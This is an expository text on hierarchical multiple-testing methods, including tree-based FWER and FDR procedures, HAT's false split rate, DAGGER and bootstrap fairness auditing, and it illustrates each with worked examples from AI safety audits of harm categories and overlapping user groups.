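Goeman and Solari improve Meinshausen's procedure by replacing the number of leaves in the tree with the number not yet rejected. After the auditor rejects two leaves in A, 14 remain, and the level for a leaf rises from 0.00625 to 0.10 / 14 = 0.0071. Holm's method improves on Bonferroni's in the same way.

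*The Inheritance Procedure* (Goeman and Finos, 2012) passes the allowance of a rejected leaf to its nearest relatives first. The shares of the two rejected leaves in A go to the other three, and the level for each of those becomes 0.031 / 3, or about 0.010. If the third p-value in A were 0.009 instead of 0.028, the inheritance procedure would reject that leaf, and the other two versions would not. If the auditor rejected all five leaves in A, their allowance would pass to the other categories, and the level for C would rise from 0.019 to 0.027.

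The tests can be improved further when a parent's null is that all its children's nulls are true. Rejecting the parent's null then implies that at least one child's null is false. If the parent has two leaves, at most one of their nulls can still be true, so the auditor can test each leaf at the significance level meant for both together. This works for the null that no leaf exceeds a limit, but not for the null that all leaves are equal, because that null can be false at a node and true at all its children. An auditor who tests splits should therefore leave this improvement out.

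All these versions stop at a parent that doesn't pass, even if high and low leaves have cancelled out in its pooled rate. Wilson's *trickle-down* procedure holds back part of the allowance for that case. With half held back and two children per node, the auditor tests the root at 0.025 instead of 0.05, then tests each child at 0.0125 if the root passes and 0.00625 if it doesn't. Meinshausen's procedure would test each child at 0.025 if the root passed and wouldn't test the children otherwise.

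### Can low power replace the adjustment?

Bowers and colleagues study trials that randomise people separately within many small blocks, such as one cohort at one college, and ask which blocks had effects. They want to test at the full 5% level whenever that is safe. Tests further down the tree include fewer people, so power falls, and the procedure seldom gets far enough to make errors deep in the tree.

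Their *error load* measures whether power falls fast enough. For every node below the root, the analyst estimates the chance of reaching it by rejecting all its ancestors, then adds up these chances. Under two assumptions discussed below, the FWER is at most 5% times the error load. If the load is 1 or less, no adjustment is needed.

If a root has ten children and the analyst is certain to reject it, its error load is 10. This gives a limit of 50%, compared with the 37% calculated above. The limit is higher because it treats all ten children as true nulls and ignores the chance of several errors occurring together.

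The condition is very hard to meet because the first level alone adds the number of children times the power at the root to the load. With two children, the load can be 1 or less only if the root's power is at most 50%, and with ten children, only if it is at most 10%. A study that meets the condition would therefore often miss the overall effect.

The true risk can be much lower than the load suggests, because most nodes may not be boundary nulls. In one of Bowers and colleagues' simulations, the effects filled one of the root's two branches, which left a single boundary null, and unadjusted testing had an FWER of 5.0%. In another, the effects filled one of four branches, and the FWER was 14.7%. An analyst can't count on the lower risk, because it depends on where the effects are, which is what the tests are meant to find.

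When the load is above 1, the analyst divides the 5% at each depth by the load at that depth. If every node in the tree has the same number of children and the analyst is sure to reject every ancestor, this gives Meinshausen's levels. The adjustment is milder than Meinshausen's only where the ancestors' tests have less power. In irregular trees, the analyst must also share the 5% among the depths.

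### The August 2026 correction

Bowers and colleagues reported that none of 25 education trials needed an adjustment, and that top-down testing found more affected blocks than Hommel's method. An anonymous journal referee then found errors in the paper, and the August 2026 correction notice withdraws both conclusions.

| | Originally reported | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Error loads in the 25 trials | 0.025 to 0.051 | 1.12 to 40.9 |
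| Trials that need an adjustment | none | all 25 |
| Blocks found from the top down | 42 | at most 33 |
| Blocks found by Hommel's method | 34 | 34 |
| FWER with branch pruning | at most 5% | 6.3% in a counterexample |

Among other mistakes, the code multiplied each node's chance of being reached by its chance of rejection. In 14 of the trials, it also used a tree with only a root node. The corrected loads assume a standardised effect of 0.20, a conventional planning value for such trials. The comparison with Hommel's method is suspended while Bowers and colleagues recompute it, and the ranking of the two methods may reverse.

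The withdrawn theorem concerned *branch pruning*. After testing one depth, the analyst drops the branches that didn't pass, recalculates the load for the rest, and tests them at a more lenient level. The counterexample meets all the theorem's conditions but has an FWER of 6.3% at a nominal level of 5%. Bowers and colleagues calculated this figure exactly, so the excess over 5% isn't simulation noise. They had checked parts of their algebra with the proof assistant Lean, but not the step that fails.

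The printed proof seems wrong to discount each surviving hypothesis for the chance of reaching it, because the procedure has already reached it by then. Suppose two categories contain real problems, and the auditor has an independent 50% chance of rejecting each category's null hypothesis. Each category has five leaves, four of which are true nulls. The auditor plans to allow a 2% chance of error among the leaves.

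Without pruning, the load for the ten leaves is 5, so the auditor tests each leaf at 0.02 / 5 = 0.004, and the chance of a false rejection is about 1.6%. With pruning, the load is 2.5 if one category survives, so the level rises to 0.008. If both survive, the level stays at 0.004, but there are twice as many true nulls to test. The chance of a false rejection is about 3.2% either way. At least one category survives 75% of the time, so the overall chance is about 2.4%, which is more than planned.

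Goeman and Solari's improvement avoids this because it reuses allowance only from rejected hypotheses, whereas pruning reuses it from branches where the test did not reject and the auditor has already risked a false rejection. In an earlier simulation based on the National Job Corps Study, a trial of job training at about 100 centres, the FWER with pruning was 5.8%. Bowers and colleagues first treated this as close enough to 5% but now attribute it to the theorem's failure.

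The proof of weak control is still valid. The calculation that produced the counterexample also found no violation when the adjusted levels were used without pruning, but the proof for those levels makes two assumptions. The first is that a true null has at most its nominal chance of rejection even after all its ancestors have been rejected. The second is that the power of the ancestors' tests hasn't been underestimated. A valid p-value doesn't guarantee the first assumption, which can fail when parent and child share data. Sharing data also breaks the independence that Yekutieli's proof requires.

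Bowers and colleagues say it is still open whether their tests meet this condition. An AI audit that reuses its graded responses has the same problem, so Meinshausen's procedure or the inheritance procedure is the safer choice. In the 25 trials, the inheritance procedure found 32 blocks, about as many as Hommel's method. It also rejected the nulls for 34 broader groups, which Hommel's method did not test.

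### Which error rate suits an AI audit?

The choice between Holm for confirmatory claims and BH for screening also applies to trees. Bowers and colleagues favour controlling the FWER when findings lead directly to action, as when a school district decides where to expand a programme and one mistake can misdirect resources.

The FDR is less suitable there because a report with many obvious findings can include doubtful ones and still have a low false share. If an auditor reports 19 subgroups that are clearly above the limit and adds a twentieth with no evidence, the false share is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. For this reason, Wilson considers the FDR too low a standard for confirmatory claims.

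Strong FWER control makes high failure rates hard to detect in narrow subgroups, however. Suppose an auditor applies Meinshausen's levels to AIR-Bench, with a 10% limit on each group's pooled failure rate and an FWER of 5%. If groups at the same level are equal in size, the test would flag one of the four broadest groups as over the limit at an observed failure rate of about 12%, and one of the 45 categories at about 20%. A leaf with 18 prompts would need nine failures, a rate of 50%. The abstract of Meinshausen's paper describes the same pattern, with power close to that of Holm's method for single variables and far higher for large clusters.

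Lynch and Guo argue that the FDR is the better measure for large-scale testing because FWER control can be too conservative. The FDR suits a safety team screening for leaves to test again. One audit can use both error rates if the auditor decides beforehand which claims fall under each. The auditor could use Meinshausen's procedure for the broad groups and categories that the public report will name, and TreeBH for the list of leaves for the safety team.

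## How can a procedure decide which subgroups to split and which to merge?

An auditor has to decide how finely to report a model's results. For example, the auditor could report one failure rate for self-harm, or separate rates for suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. Shao and colleagues start with a known tree of subgroups and use hypothesis tests to decide which branches to report as a single group. The null hypothesis at each node is that all the leaves below it are equal, so they stay together unless the test rejects that hypothesis.

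A procedure can hide real differences by merging too many subgroups or create false ones by splitting too many. Shao and colleagues limit the false differences and measure a report's power by how many real differences it captures.

### Counting false splits

Shao and colleagues count one split for each group added to the report. Dividing one category into five groups therefore counts as four splits, and a report with *M* groups contains *M* − 1 splits.

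The number of false splits is a sum over the sets of leaves that truly share a value. Each set contributes the number of reported groups that contain any of its leaves, minus one.

false split proportion = false splits / (reported groups − 1)

Suppose the 12 leaves of a tree truly form three groups, and an analyst reports four by dividing one of the three in two. Four groups require three splits, and one of these is false, so the false split proportion is 1/3. A report with only one group has a proportion of zero because it has no splits. The *false split rate* (FSR) is the average of this proportion over repeated uses of the procedure.

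In a binary tree, where every node above the leaves has two children, each rejection turns one group into two, so the number of splits equals the number of rejections. The number of false splits likewise equals the number of false rejections. The FSR therefore equals the FDR.

In other trees, rejecting a node with *k* children adds *k* − 1 splits. Shao and colleagues give an example with 44 rejected nodes, two of which (4.5%) are false rejections. But one of those two nodes has 80 leaves directly beneath it. Together, the two errors break 82 equal leaves into 81 groups, which makes 80 false splits. The whole report has 161 groups and 160 splits, so half its splits are false.

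An analyst could try to avoid the problem by making the tree binary and controlling the FDR. A category with five subcategories would then need extra levels, such as one that first separates two of them from the other three. Shao and colleagues object that there are many ways to make the tree binary, and each would give a different procedure.

### The HAT procedure

Shao and colleagues call their procedure *hierarchical aggregation testing*, or HAT. It works from the top down:

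1. Calculate a p-value for each node above the leaves, for the null hypothesis that all its leaves are equal.
2. Split the root without testing it.
3. At the next depth, test the nodes whose parents were split. Split each node whose p-value is no larger than its threshold.
4. Repeat until no more nodes split. The leaves under each unsplit node form one group.

When the p-values are independent, the threshold for a node is

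threshold = (1 / Δ) × *x* / (*n* × (1 − 1/Δ²) × *h* + *x*)

where *x* = FSR limit × leaves under the node × splits so far. Here *n* is the number of leaves in the tree, and Δ is the largest number of children that any node has. The splits so far include those the analyst is now making at the same depth. As in BH, the analyst looks for the largest number of new splits that is consistent with the thresholds it produces.

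The term *h* is at least 1 and makes the threshold stricter when many splits are still possible further down. Shao and colleagues need it even when the p-values are independent, because rejections near the top affect which false splits can occur below and how many splits the report contains.

The threshold rises with the number of leaves under the node. This helps the broad groups near the top, where there are few earlier splits to raise it. The threshold is always below 1/Δ. If one category in an audit had 30 subcategories, the threshold at every node in the tree would be below 1/30, or about 0.033, even for categories with only three subcategories.

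Shao and colleagues prove that independence holds, even though a parent and its child share data, for a simple test that compares only the average values of a node's children. The parent's test uses the child's overall average, while the child's own test uses only the differences within the child, and these two quantities are independent for normally distributed measurements with equal variance. Failure rates should come close to meeting these conditions if every leaf has the same, fairly large number of prompts.

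However, comparing averages can miss differences that cancel out. Shao and colleagues therefore offer an alternative that uses Simes' rule to combine the node's own p-value with those of all the nodes below it. Including the node's own p-value lets the test detect a difference between two branches that are each uniform inside. The combined p-values are no longer independent, so the analyst needs stricter thresholds that hold under any dependence.

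### Two categories with three subcategories each

Suppose an audit has two categories, A and B, with three subcategories each and 200 prompts per subcategory. The auditor limits the FSR to 10%.

| Category | Failures per 200 prompts | p-value for equal rates | HAT threshold | Reported failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 12, 11 | 0.91 | 0.048 | 5.5% for the whole category |
| B | 12, 30, 34 | 0.002 | 0.048 | 6%, 15% and 17% |

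The p-values come from the test of equal rates described earlier. In A, the pooled rate is 33 / 600 = 5.5%, so if the rates were equal, each subcategory would have 11 failures on average, with a variance of 200 × 0.055 × 0.945 = 10.4. The squared gaps between the actual counts and 11 are 1, 1 and 0, so the test statistic is (1 + 1 + 0) / 10.4 = 0.19. This statistic would average about 2 for three subcategories with equal rates, and the p-value for 0.19 is 0.91.

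In B, the pooled rate is 76 / 600 = 12.7%, which gives 25.3 expected failures and a variance of 22.1. The gaps are −13.3, 4.7 and 8.7, and their squares add up to 274.7. Dividing by the variance gives 12.4, for a p-value of 0.002.

For the threshold, the tree has six leaves and no node has more than three children, so *n* = 6 and Δ = 3. The root's two children count as one split. HAT first considers splitting both A and B, which would add four more splits and give a threshold of 0.073. A's p-value is far above that. Splitting only B adds two, for a total of three:

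- *x* = 0.10 × 3 × 3 = 0.9
- *n* × (1 − 1/Δ²) × *h* = 6 × 8/9 × 1 = 5.33
- threshold = 1/3 × 0.9 / (5.33 + 0.9) = 0.048

*h* is 1 because B's subcategories cannot be split further. B passes easily, and it would also pass under the stricter threshold for dependent p-values, which is about 0.02. The auditor reports four groups: A as a whole and each of B's three subcategories.

### Similar rates in separate groups

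B's second and third subcategories have failure rates of 15% and 17%. A direct comparison gives a p-value of 0.59, so there is no evidence that they differ. HAT separates them anyway, because it separates all of B's children when it rejects B's null hypothesis.

B's first subcategory has a failure rate of 6%, close to the 5.5% for A. HAT can't put them in the same group, because the tree has no branch that contains A and only that part of B.

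The 10% limit on false splits does not cover either problem. Suppose the true rate is 5.5% throughout A and in B's first subcategory, and 16% in B's other two. Two distinct rates need only one split, but the auditor's report has three. By the general definition, two of the three are false. But Shao and colleagues' guarantee compares the report with the simplest correct grouping that the tree allows. That grouping has four groups, as the report does, so by this standard the report has no false splits.

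The auditor can therefore say that the failure rate varies within B, but not that all three subcategories differ from one another. The auditor can compare pairs of subcategories to find out which ones differ. As the previous section explained, after rejecting equality among three subgroups at 5%, the auditor can test each pair at 5% without raising the FWER for that category. Here the first subcategory has a significantly lower failure rate than the second (p = 0.003) and the third (p = 0.0006), but the second and third do not differ significantly.

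A more detailed taxonomy could also help. If B had an intermediate node containing its second and third subcategories, HAT could split B and keep those two together. The auditor would have to add that node before seeing the results, because the guarantee applies to a tree fixed in advance. *Consensus Tree Estimation with False Discovery Control via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) distinguishes this fixed-tree setting from its own problem of estimating the tree.

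HAT also separates A from B without testing whether they differ. This does no harm in the example, because comparing their pooled rates gives a p-value of about 0.00002. But if B had also had 10, 12 and 11 failures, HAT would still have reported A and B as two groups. If all six true rates were equal, that would be the report's only split, and it would always be false. The guarantee therefore requires a real difference somewhere in the tree.

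An auditor who isn't sure of this can test the root at 10% first and report a single group if the test doesn't reject. If all the rates are equal, the chance of reporting any split is then at most 10%, which also keeps the FSR within 10%. If some rates differ, the extra test can only replace HAT's report with one that has no splits, so it can't raise the FSR.

### How HAT did in simulations

Shao and colleagues compared HAT with one of Lynch and Guo's procedures, which controls the FDR. In one simulation, the root had five children with different values. Between one and four of them had ten leaves each, and the others were leaves themselves. Leaves under the same child had equal values. HAT kept the FSR within limits of 10%, 20% and 30%, while Lynch and Guo's procedure exceeded them. In this tree, one error can greatly increase the proportion of false splits. Splitting the root adds only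 four true splits, while wrongly splitting a child into its ten leaves adds nine false ones, so a single error makes 9 of 13 splits false.

On binary trees with 1,000 leaves, both procedures kept the FSR within the limit. Lynch and Guo's procedure found slightly more of the true splits at a 10% limit, and HAT found more at higher limits, especially when there were many true groups deep in the tree. An auditor would rarely accept a limit above 10%, so HAT's main advantage is its guarantee for trees with larger families.

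Another simulation tested the two kinds of p-value on a tree with 243 leaves, where every node above the leaves had three children. The group values could be positive or negative, so they often cancelled out in the average of a broad branch. Simes' rule with the stricter thresholds gave a lower FSR and higher power than the simple comparison of averages. Shao and colleagues explain that large differences near the leaves may not produce large ones higher up. Harm categories with one very bad subcategory and several good ones could have the same problem, so Simes' rule seems the better choice for trees with several levels.

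### Stock volatility

Shao and colleagues applied HAT to the share prices of 2,538 US companies from 2015 to 2019. For each company, they took the logarithm of *volatility*, or how much the price moved within a day. The tree was a standard industry classification that divides sectors into subsectors, industry groups and narrower industries. It had 702 nodes above the leaves, and ten of them had more than 30 children.

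With the FSR limited to 5%, HAT reduced the 2,538 companies to 40 groups. Of these, 21 were whole sectors, eight were subsectors, ten were industry groups and one was a single company. The only two sectors it split were one in manufacturing and the finance and insurance sector.

The 40 groups result from 39 splits. Since 39 × 0.05 ≈ 2, Shao and colleagues conclude that at most about two of these splits should be false. This is only a rough guide, because the FSR, like the FDR, is an average over repeated studies.

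More than half the splits also come from the root, which HAT did not test. The top level has 23 sectors, 21 undivided and two divided further, and separating them takes 22 splits. The other 17 splits come from rejections at four nodes. Some of the untested splits separate sectors with nearly identical results. For example, construction and professional services both have a mean log-volatility of −7.55.

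Splits within the sectors can also separate similar groups, as in category B. HAT divided credit companies into three groups. The one for banks and other deposit-takers had a mean of −8.27, clearly below the means of −7.67 and −7.59 for the other two. HAT also separated those two groups, although their means are close and one has only nine companies.

In the same tree, wrongly splitting the largest family, commercial banking, would create 253 false splits because it has 254 companies. Shao and colleagues simulated a case in which this was the only false rejection. It made up about 4.5% of the rejections, but the false splits it created made up about 80% of all splits. A procedure that controls only the FDR could therefore meet a 5% limit and still produce mostly false splits.

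### Taxi fares

The other application used 13.5 million New York taxi trips from December 2013, made by 32,704 drivers. Shao and colleagues predicted each driver's total fares for the month from how many trips started in each of 194 neighbourhoods. The equal-leaves null for a group of neighbourhoods was that a trip from any of them adds the same amount to the prediction.

The tree's root had the five boroughs as its children, and within each borough the tree grouped neighbourhoods by location. With the FSR limited to 5%, HAT found 45 groups. It left the Bronx and Staten Island whole and divided Brooklyn into seven groups, Queens into 14 and Manhattan into 22.

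Shao and colleagues then tested how well these groups predicted fares for a randomly held-out 20% of drivers. The mean squared error was 95.4 with HAT's 45 groups, compared with 95.8 for the lasso, a standard regression method, which treated all 194 neighbourhoods separately. The error was 147.4 with only the five boroughs, and 102.6 when they cut every branch at the same depth and chose the depth that worked best.

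HAT therefore produced a much shorter description with no loss of accuracy. The comparison with a fixed depth suggests that some parts of the city needed finer groups than others. This matters for AI audits, which often report every category at the same level of detail. But good predictions don't prove that each split is real. An earlier method, which Shao and colleagues also used as the starting point for their p-values, found 43 groups with almost the same error (95.7).

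To check HAT's splits against a known answer, Shao and colleagues treated the 45 groups as the truth, generated 100 sets of artificial fares from them, and ran HAT on each set.

| FSR limit | Actual FSR | True splits found |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 58% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 60% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 64% |

The actual FSR was far below the limit, so HAT was much more conservative than necessary. Raising the limit from 5% to 50% barely increased the number of true splits it found, so an auditor looking for more differences in a similar audit would gain little from a higher limit.

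The number of groups also depended on the amount of data. HAT found 45 groups with all the drivers, 42 with half of them, 34 with a quarter, and 17 with 1,022 drivers, about a thirty-second of the total. A merged group therefore means only that the data did not show a difference. If an auditor tested one AI system with far more prompts than another, the report on the first system could contain more groups even if both had the same pattern of failures.

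### Grouping without a tree

An auditor who doesn't need groups that follow the taxonomy can group the results by failure rate alone. Scott and Knott (1974), in *A Cluster Analysis Method for Grouping Means in the Analysis of Variance*, proposed a way to do this that is still in use. Jelihovschi, Faria and Allaman, in *ScottKnott*, describe the steps:

1. Sort the averages from lowest to highest.
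2. Consider every cut between two neighbours, and choose the one that makes the two sides differ most.
3. Test whether the two sides differ significantly. If they don't, keep all the averages in one group.
4. If they do, repeat the procedure on each side.

The six subcategories in A and B could form two groups in 31 ways, but sorting them by failure count leaves only five cuts to consider. The sorted counts are 10, 11, 12, 12, 30 and 34, and the best cut is between 12 and 30. The difference between the two sides is highly significant and neither side divides further, so the auditor would report two groups, with failure rates of 5.6% and 16%. B's first subcategory joins those in A, and B's other two stay together, so this method avoids both problems that the tree caused.

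It also often gives clearer groups than pairwise tests do. When Jelihovschi and colleagues applied it to the yields of 16 sorghum varieties, it divided the varieties into two groups. Tukey's test, a standard pairwise method, produced three overlapping groups, with almost all the varieties in all three.

But the groups can be harder to use. The low-failure group contains all of A and one part of B, so a reader can't tell from it whether B as a category needs attention. The boundary between groups can also be misleading. If 40 subgroups had true rates that rose steadily from 5% to 20%, the method would have to put two neighbours with almost equal rates in different groups.

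The error control is weaker too. Jelihovschi and colleagues stress that a 5% level applies to each test, not to the whole procedure. In the example, after making the correct cut, the auditor tests each side at 5%. If the rates within each side are equal, the chance of at least one false split is about 10%, and this chance grows with the number of true groups. They cite simulations in which the error rates were nearly always close to the nominal level, but the procedure has no guarantee like HAT's.

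Neither basic method ignores differences too small to matter. If A's subcategories kept their failure rates of 5%, 6% and 5.5% but had 20,000 prompts each, the p-value would fall from 0.91 to about 0.00007, and HAT would split them. *From Brittle to Robust* (2026), which compares ways of using language models to label data for software engineering, modifies Scott and Knott's method to split a group only if the difference between the two sides is both statistically significant and larger than a small effect. An auditor could also drop splits with small differences from HAT's report, but the FSR limit might not hold for the remaining splits.

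## How are overlapping user groups audited?

Harm categories fit into a tree because each narrow category belongs to one broader category, but user groups can overlap without one containing the other. For example, a 20-year-old woman belongs both to the group of women and to the group of people under 25. To put users in a tree, an auditor has to divide them by one attribute first and then divide each part by the next.

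### The order of the attributes

Suppose an auditor runs 800 prompts, 200 for each of four kinds of user, and sets a failure limit of 10%.

| Failures | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 34 of 200 (17%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 58 of 400 (14.5%) |
| 25 or over | 10 of 200 (5%) | 14 of 200 (7%) | 24 of 400 (6%) |
| All ages | 44 of 400 (11%) | 38 of 400 (9.5%) | 82 of 800 (10.3%) |

The auditor tests the pooled rate of each broad group and tests its subgroups only if that rate is significantly above the limit. If the auditor splits by age first, the rate for the under-25 group is significantly above the limit (p = 0.003), so the auditor tests women under 25 and finds a clear problem (p = 0.0015). If the auditor splits the same data by sex first, the p-value for women is about 0.3 and the rate for men is below the limit, so the auditor stops without testing women under 25.

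Simes' rule solves the problem here because it gives a p-value of 0.003 both for women and for people under 25, so the test reaches young women whichever attribute comes first. The order can still change the thresholds, because it determines which groups are siblings. Three attributes can be ordered in six ways, and an auditor who tried all six and reported the most striking result would lose the error guarantee.

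### Groups with several parents

The auditor can avoid choosing an order by placing young women under two parent groups, women and people under 25. The groups then form a *directed acyclic graph*, which is like a tree except that a group can have several parents. *DAGGER* (Ramdas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a top-down procedure for such graphs. It tests a group only after rejecting the null hypotheses of all its parents, and it controls the FDR over the whole graph.

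The threshold for a group is

threshold = FDR limit × (leaves under the group / leaves in the graph) × (*m* + *r* − 1) / *m*

Here *r* is the number of rejections so far, including those the auditor is now making, and *m* is the number of groups in the branch, including the group itself. A group with two parents counts as half a group for each parent. In the example, each broad group therefore has two half-leaves, which count as one leaf, and adding the broad group itself gives an *m* of 2.

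With p-values from Simes' rule and a limit of 5%, DAGGER works as follows:

1. Women and people under 25 both have p-values of 0.003. For two rejections, the threshold is 0.05 × 1/4 × 3/2 = 0.019, so both pass. Men and people aged 25 or over don't.
2. Women under 25 are the only leaf with two rejected parents. Their threshold is 0.05 × 1/4 × 3 = 0.0375, and their p-value of 0.0015 passes.

If the auditor uses pooled rates instead, women as a whole don't pass, so DAGGER never tests young women. Requiring every parent to pass makes the graph stricter than the tree that starts with age. Ramdas and colleagues suggest that future work could require at least one parent to pass, rather than all of them.

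On a tree, DAGGER is the same as Lynch and Guo's procedure for positive dependence, and on a flat list it is the same as BH. DAGGER's guarantee covers independent or positively dependent p-values. If an auditor computes the p-values for the broader groups with Simes' rule, only the leaves have to meet this condition, which is plausible for separate sets of prompts and a fixed limit. DAGGER also doesn't need a group's p-value until all its parents have passed, so an auditor could wait until then to write prompts for an intersection.

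A stricter version allows any dependence among the p-values. On a graph of 307 gene groups, with data from 72 leukaemia patients and an FDR limit of 0.1%, the strict version rejected 177 hypotheses and the standard one 195. The extra protection reduced the number of rejections only slightly there, unlike in the earlier TreeBH example.

*A New Approach for Large Scale Multiple Testing* (Guo, Lynch and Romano, 2018) also requires all parents to pass, but its procedure counts rejections over the whole graph before setting any threshold, so the auditor needs all the p-values at the start. In the example, with the paper's recommended setting, the three rejections together give the broad groups a threshold of 0.034 instead of 0.019.

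In a simulation by Guo and colleagues with 3,003 hypotheses in three layers, this procedure had more power than flat BH, but the simulated effects were strongest in the top layer, which favours any top-down method. On real data with 10,362 gene groups, it rejected 5,705 hypotheses at a 5% FDR limit, compared with 5,542 for BH. The proof requires independent p-values, and p-values from overlapping groups are dependent because the groups share data. The FDR stayed below 5% when Guo and colleagues gave every pair of tests the same correlation, but correlations between overlapping user groups are less regular.

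### Equal on each attribute, unequal at the intersection

Now suppose the model fails on 16% of prompts from women under 25 and from men aged 25 or over, and on 4% of prompts from the other two groups. The failure rate is then 10% for women, men, people under 25 and people aged 25 or over. Separate audits by sex and by age would find no difference, although some users face four times the failure rate of others.

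Kearns and colleagues called this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018). Groups can have equal rates on each attribute taken separately and still differ widely when the attributes are combined. A procedure that stops when the broad groups show no gap will miss this difference, whichever attribute it tests first. Arranging the groups in a graph doesn't help if the auditor tests pooled rates. The differences cancel out when pooled, as they can when a harm category contains a bad subcategory, but here this happens in every broad group at once.

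Starting from the leaves does help. If there are 200 prompts per group and the observed rates match the true ones, the two bad intersections each have a p-value of 0.005. Simes' rule then gives each of the four broad groups a p-value of 0.011, and DAGGER rejects all four and then both intersections.

The auditor could also skip the hierarchy and run BH on all eight groups. The two smallest p-values are well below the second threshold of 0.0125, so BH finds both intersections. But the number of groups grows quickly with more attributes and values. Three attributes with three, four and five values produce 119 groups, 60 of which are full intersections. With 4,000 prompts, each full intersection would have only about 67, so some analysts use regression to estimate the rates of small intersections.

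### Flagging groups without a hierarchy

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, test every group directly. They need only a model's predictions and the true outcomes on data the developer did not use for training. A group's gap is its average result minus a target, such as the average for everyone. The null hypothesis is that the gap is no larger than a tolerance.

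They calculate the p-values with the *bootstrap*, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the data:

1. Draw a sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Recalculate every group's gap, and repeat this many times.
3. Use the typical distance between the new gaps and the original gap as the group's standard error.
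4. Subtract the tolerance from the original gap, divide by the standard error, and convert the result to a p-value.
5. Apply BH to the p-values of all the groups.

For example, if a group's gap is 12 points, the tolerance is 5 and the standard error is 3, the gap is (12 − 5) / 3 = 2.3 standard errors above the tolerance, and the p-value is 0.01.

Cherian and Candès used this method to audit the COMPAS reoffending score with data on 6,781 people. They formed groups from race, sex and age. They give the number of groups as 58 in one place and 48 in another. The false positive rate is the share of people labelled high-risk among those who did not reoffend within two years. Cherian and Candès looked for groups where this rate was more than 5 points above the average, while limiting the FDR to 10%.

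Earlier work had found a higher false positive rate for African-American defendants than for Caucasian defendants. The new audit traced this gap to younger African-American defendants. It also flagged nearly every group under 25, so the problem affected young defendants more generally, which an audit of race alone could not have shown.

They also looked for groups with a low *positive predictive value*, the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. They flagged women, women under 25, and Caucasian women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the smallest may account for much of the gap in the other two, but BH still counts them as three discoveries.

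### When does the guarantee cover overlapping groups?

Cherian and Candès prove that, in large samples, their p-values have the independence or positive dependence that BH needs. They assume that the auditor knows the target in advance, and that either the groups don't overlap or every result is a yes or a no. They also assume that each group has a reasonable share of the data and some variation in its results.

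Yes-or-no results help because anyone who belongs to two groups affects both in the same direction. If the model fails on a prompt from a woman under 25, the failure rate rises both for women and for people under 25. Flat BH is valid for overlapping user groups if an AI audit grades each response as a pass or a failure, compares each group with a fixed limit, and has enough items.

The COMPAS audit doesn't fully meet these conditions because it used the average from the same data as its target. A run of bad results in one group raises the average and makes other groups look better, which can cause negative dependence. Cherian and Candès expect BH to work anyway. In 1,000 simulated audits of a model that predicts income from census data, the FDR was well below the 10% limit, even when they estimated the target. But few of the true gaps were close to the tolerance, so false flags were unlikely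 whatever the dependence. The simulation is therefore only weak evidence that the unmet condition doesn't matter.

### Flagging and certifying

To *certify* a group, the auditor has to show that its gap is within the tolerance, and failing to flag the group doesn't show that. Suppose a group's measured gap is 6 points, the tolerance is 5 and the standard error is 4. The p-value is 0.40, so the auditor can't flag the group, but the true gap could easily be 10 points, so the auditor can't certify it either. The auditor will likewise be unable to flag or certify many small intersections.

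Cherian and Candès apply a stricter standard to certificates than to flags because they consider it worse to call a harmful model fair than to investigate a group unnecessarily. They control the FDR for flags, but limit the chance of making any error in the certificates by calculating bounds that hold for all the groups at once.

These bounds also come from the bootstrap. In each bootstrap sample, the auditor records the largest deviation across all groups. The value that 95% of these deviations fall below gives a margin that covers all groups at once with about 95% probability. This method accounts for overlap automatically, because overlapping groups deviate together in the bootstrap samples.

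Cherian and Candès scale the deviations by group size. Otherwise, the smallest groups would produce nearly all the largest deviations, and every group would get a margin as wide as theirs. For groups above a chosen size, such as 1% of the data, the margin shrinks with the square root of the group's size, as in an ordinary confidence interval. For smaller groups, it is much wider.

The bounds can be too narrow in small samples. In simulations, bounds meant to hold for every group in 90% of audits did so in 81–87% of audits with 100 or 200 observations, and in 88–91% with 1,600.

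Northpointe, which created COMPAS, defended it by arguing that its positive predictive value was no lower for African-American defendants than for Caucasian defendants. Cherian and Candès certified this claim with data on 2,525 people labelled high-risk. With 90% confidence, the value was at least 1.87 points higher for African-American defendants. A score can therefore pass an audit of one measure and fail on another.

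### Empirical likelihood

Two papers from 2026 replace the bootstrap with *empirical likelihood*. This method starts by giving every observation equal weight, which reproduces the observed gap. The auditor then finds the smallest change to the weights that would bring the gap down to the tolerance. The larger this change, the stronger the evidence that the true gap exceeds the tolerance. In large samples, the size of the change follows a known distribution, so the auditor doesn't need to resample the data.

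*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared empirical likelihood with the bootstrap in simulations with two to ten groups and 2,000 to 8,000 observations. The 95% confidence regions from empirical likelihood contained the true gaps 94–95% of the time, compared with 89–93% for the bootstrap. A simplified version of empirical likelihood was over 1,000 times faster than the bootstrap, although its coverage fell to 91% in the hardest case. The speed will rarely matter, because the bootstrap needed only about 1.5 seconds per simulated audit.

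In a test of flagging with two groups, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at the 5% level, the false flag rate stayed below 2%. When the groups' gaps were 0.125 and 0.375, both above the tolerance of 0.05, the method found 76% of the violations.

Tang and colleagues' "certificate of fairness" is much weaker than Cherian and Candès's, because it only requires that the test fail to reject a gap of zero. A smaller audit therefore makes the certificate easier to get.

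In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) use "certification" in the opposite sense, to mean showing that a gap is larger than the tolerance. They offer one test for certifying such violations and two for screening, where missing a problem is worse than raising a false alarm. They applied each test, combined with BH at 5%, to simulated data from 26 separate groups with about 38 observations each. The table shows results for normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1.

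| Test | False flag rate when every group is exactly at the tolerance | Violations found, 0.25 above the tolerance | Violations found, 0.50 above the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t-test | 3% | 25% | 90% |
| Certification test | 5% | 29% | 91% |
| Basic screening test | 27% | 32% | 89% |
| Stronger screening test | 90% | 59% | 95% |

The stronger screening test found twice as many of the smaller violations as the certification test, but it flagged at least one group in 90% of audits with no violations. The basic screening test had almost no more power than the certification test and many more false flags. Tang and colleagues don't claim that BH controls the false flag rate for either screening test. An auditor who wants more sensitivity could instead run the certification test with BH at 20%, which would still have a stated limit on false flags.

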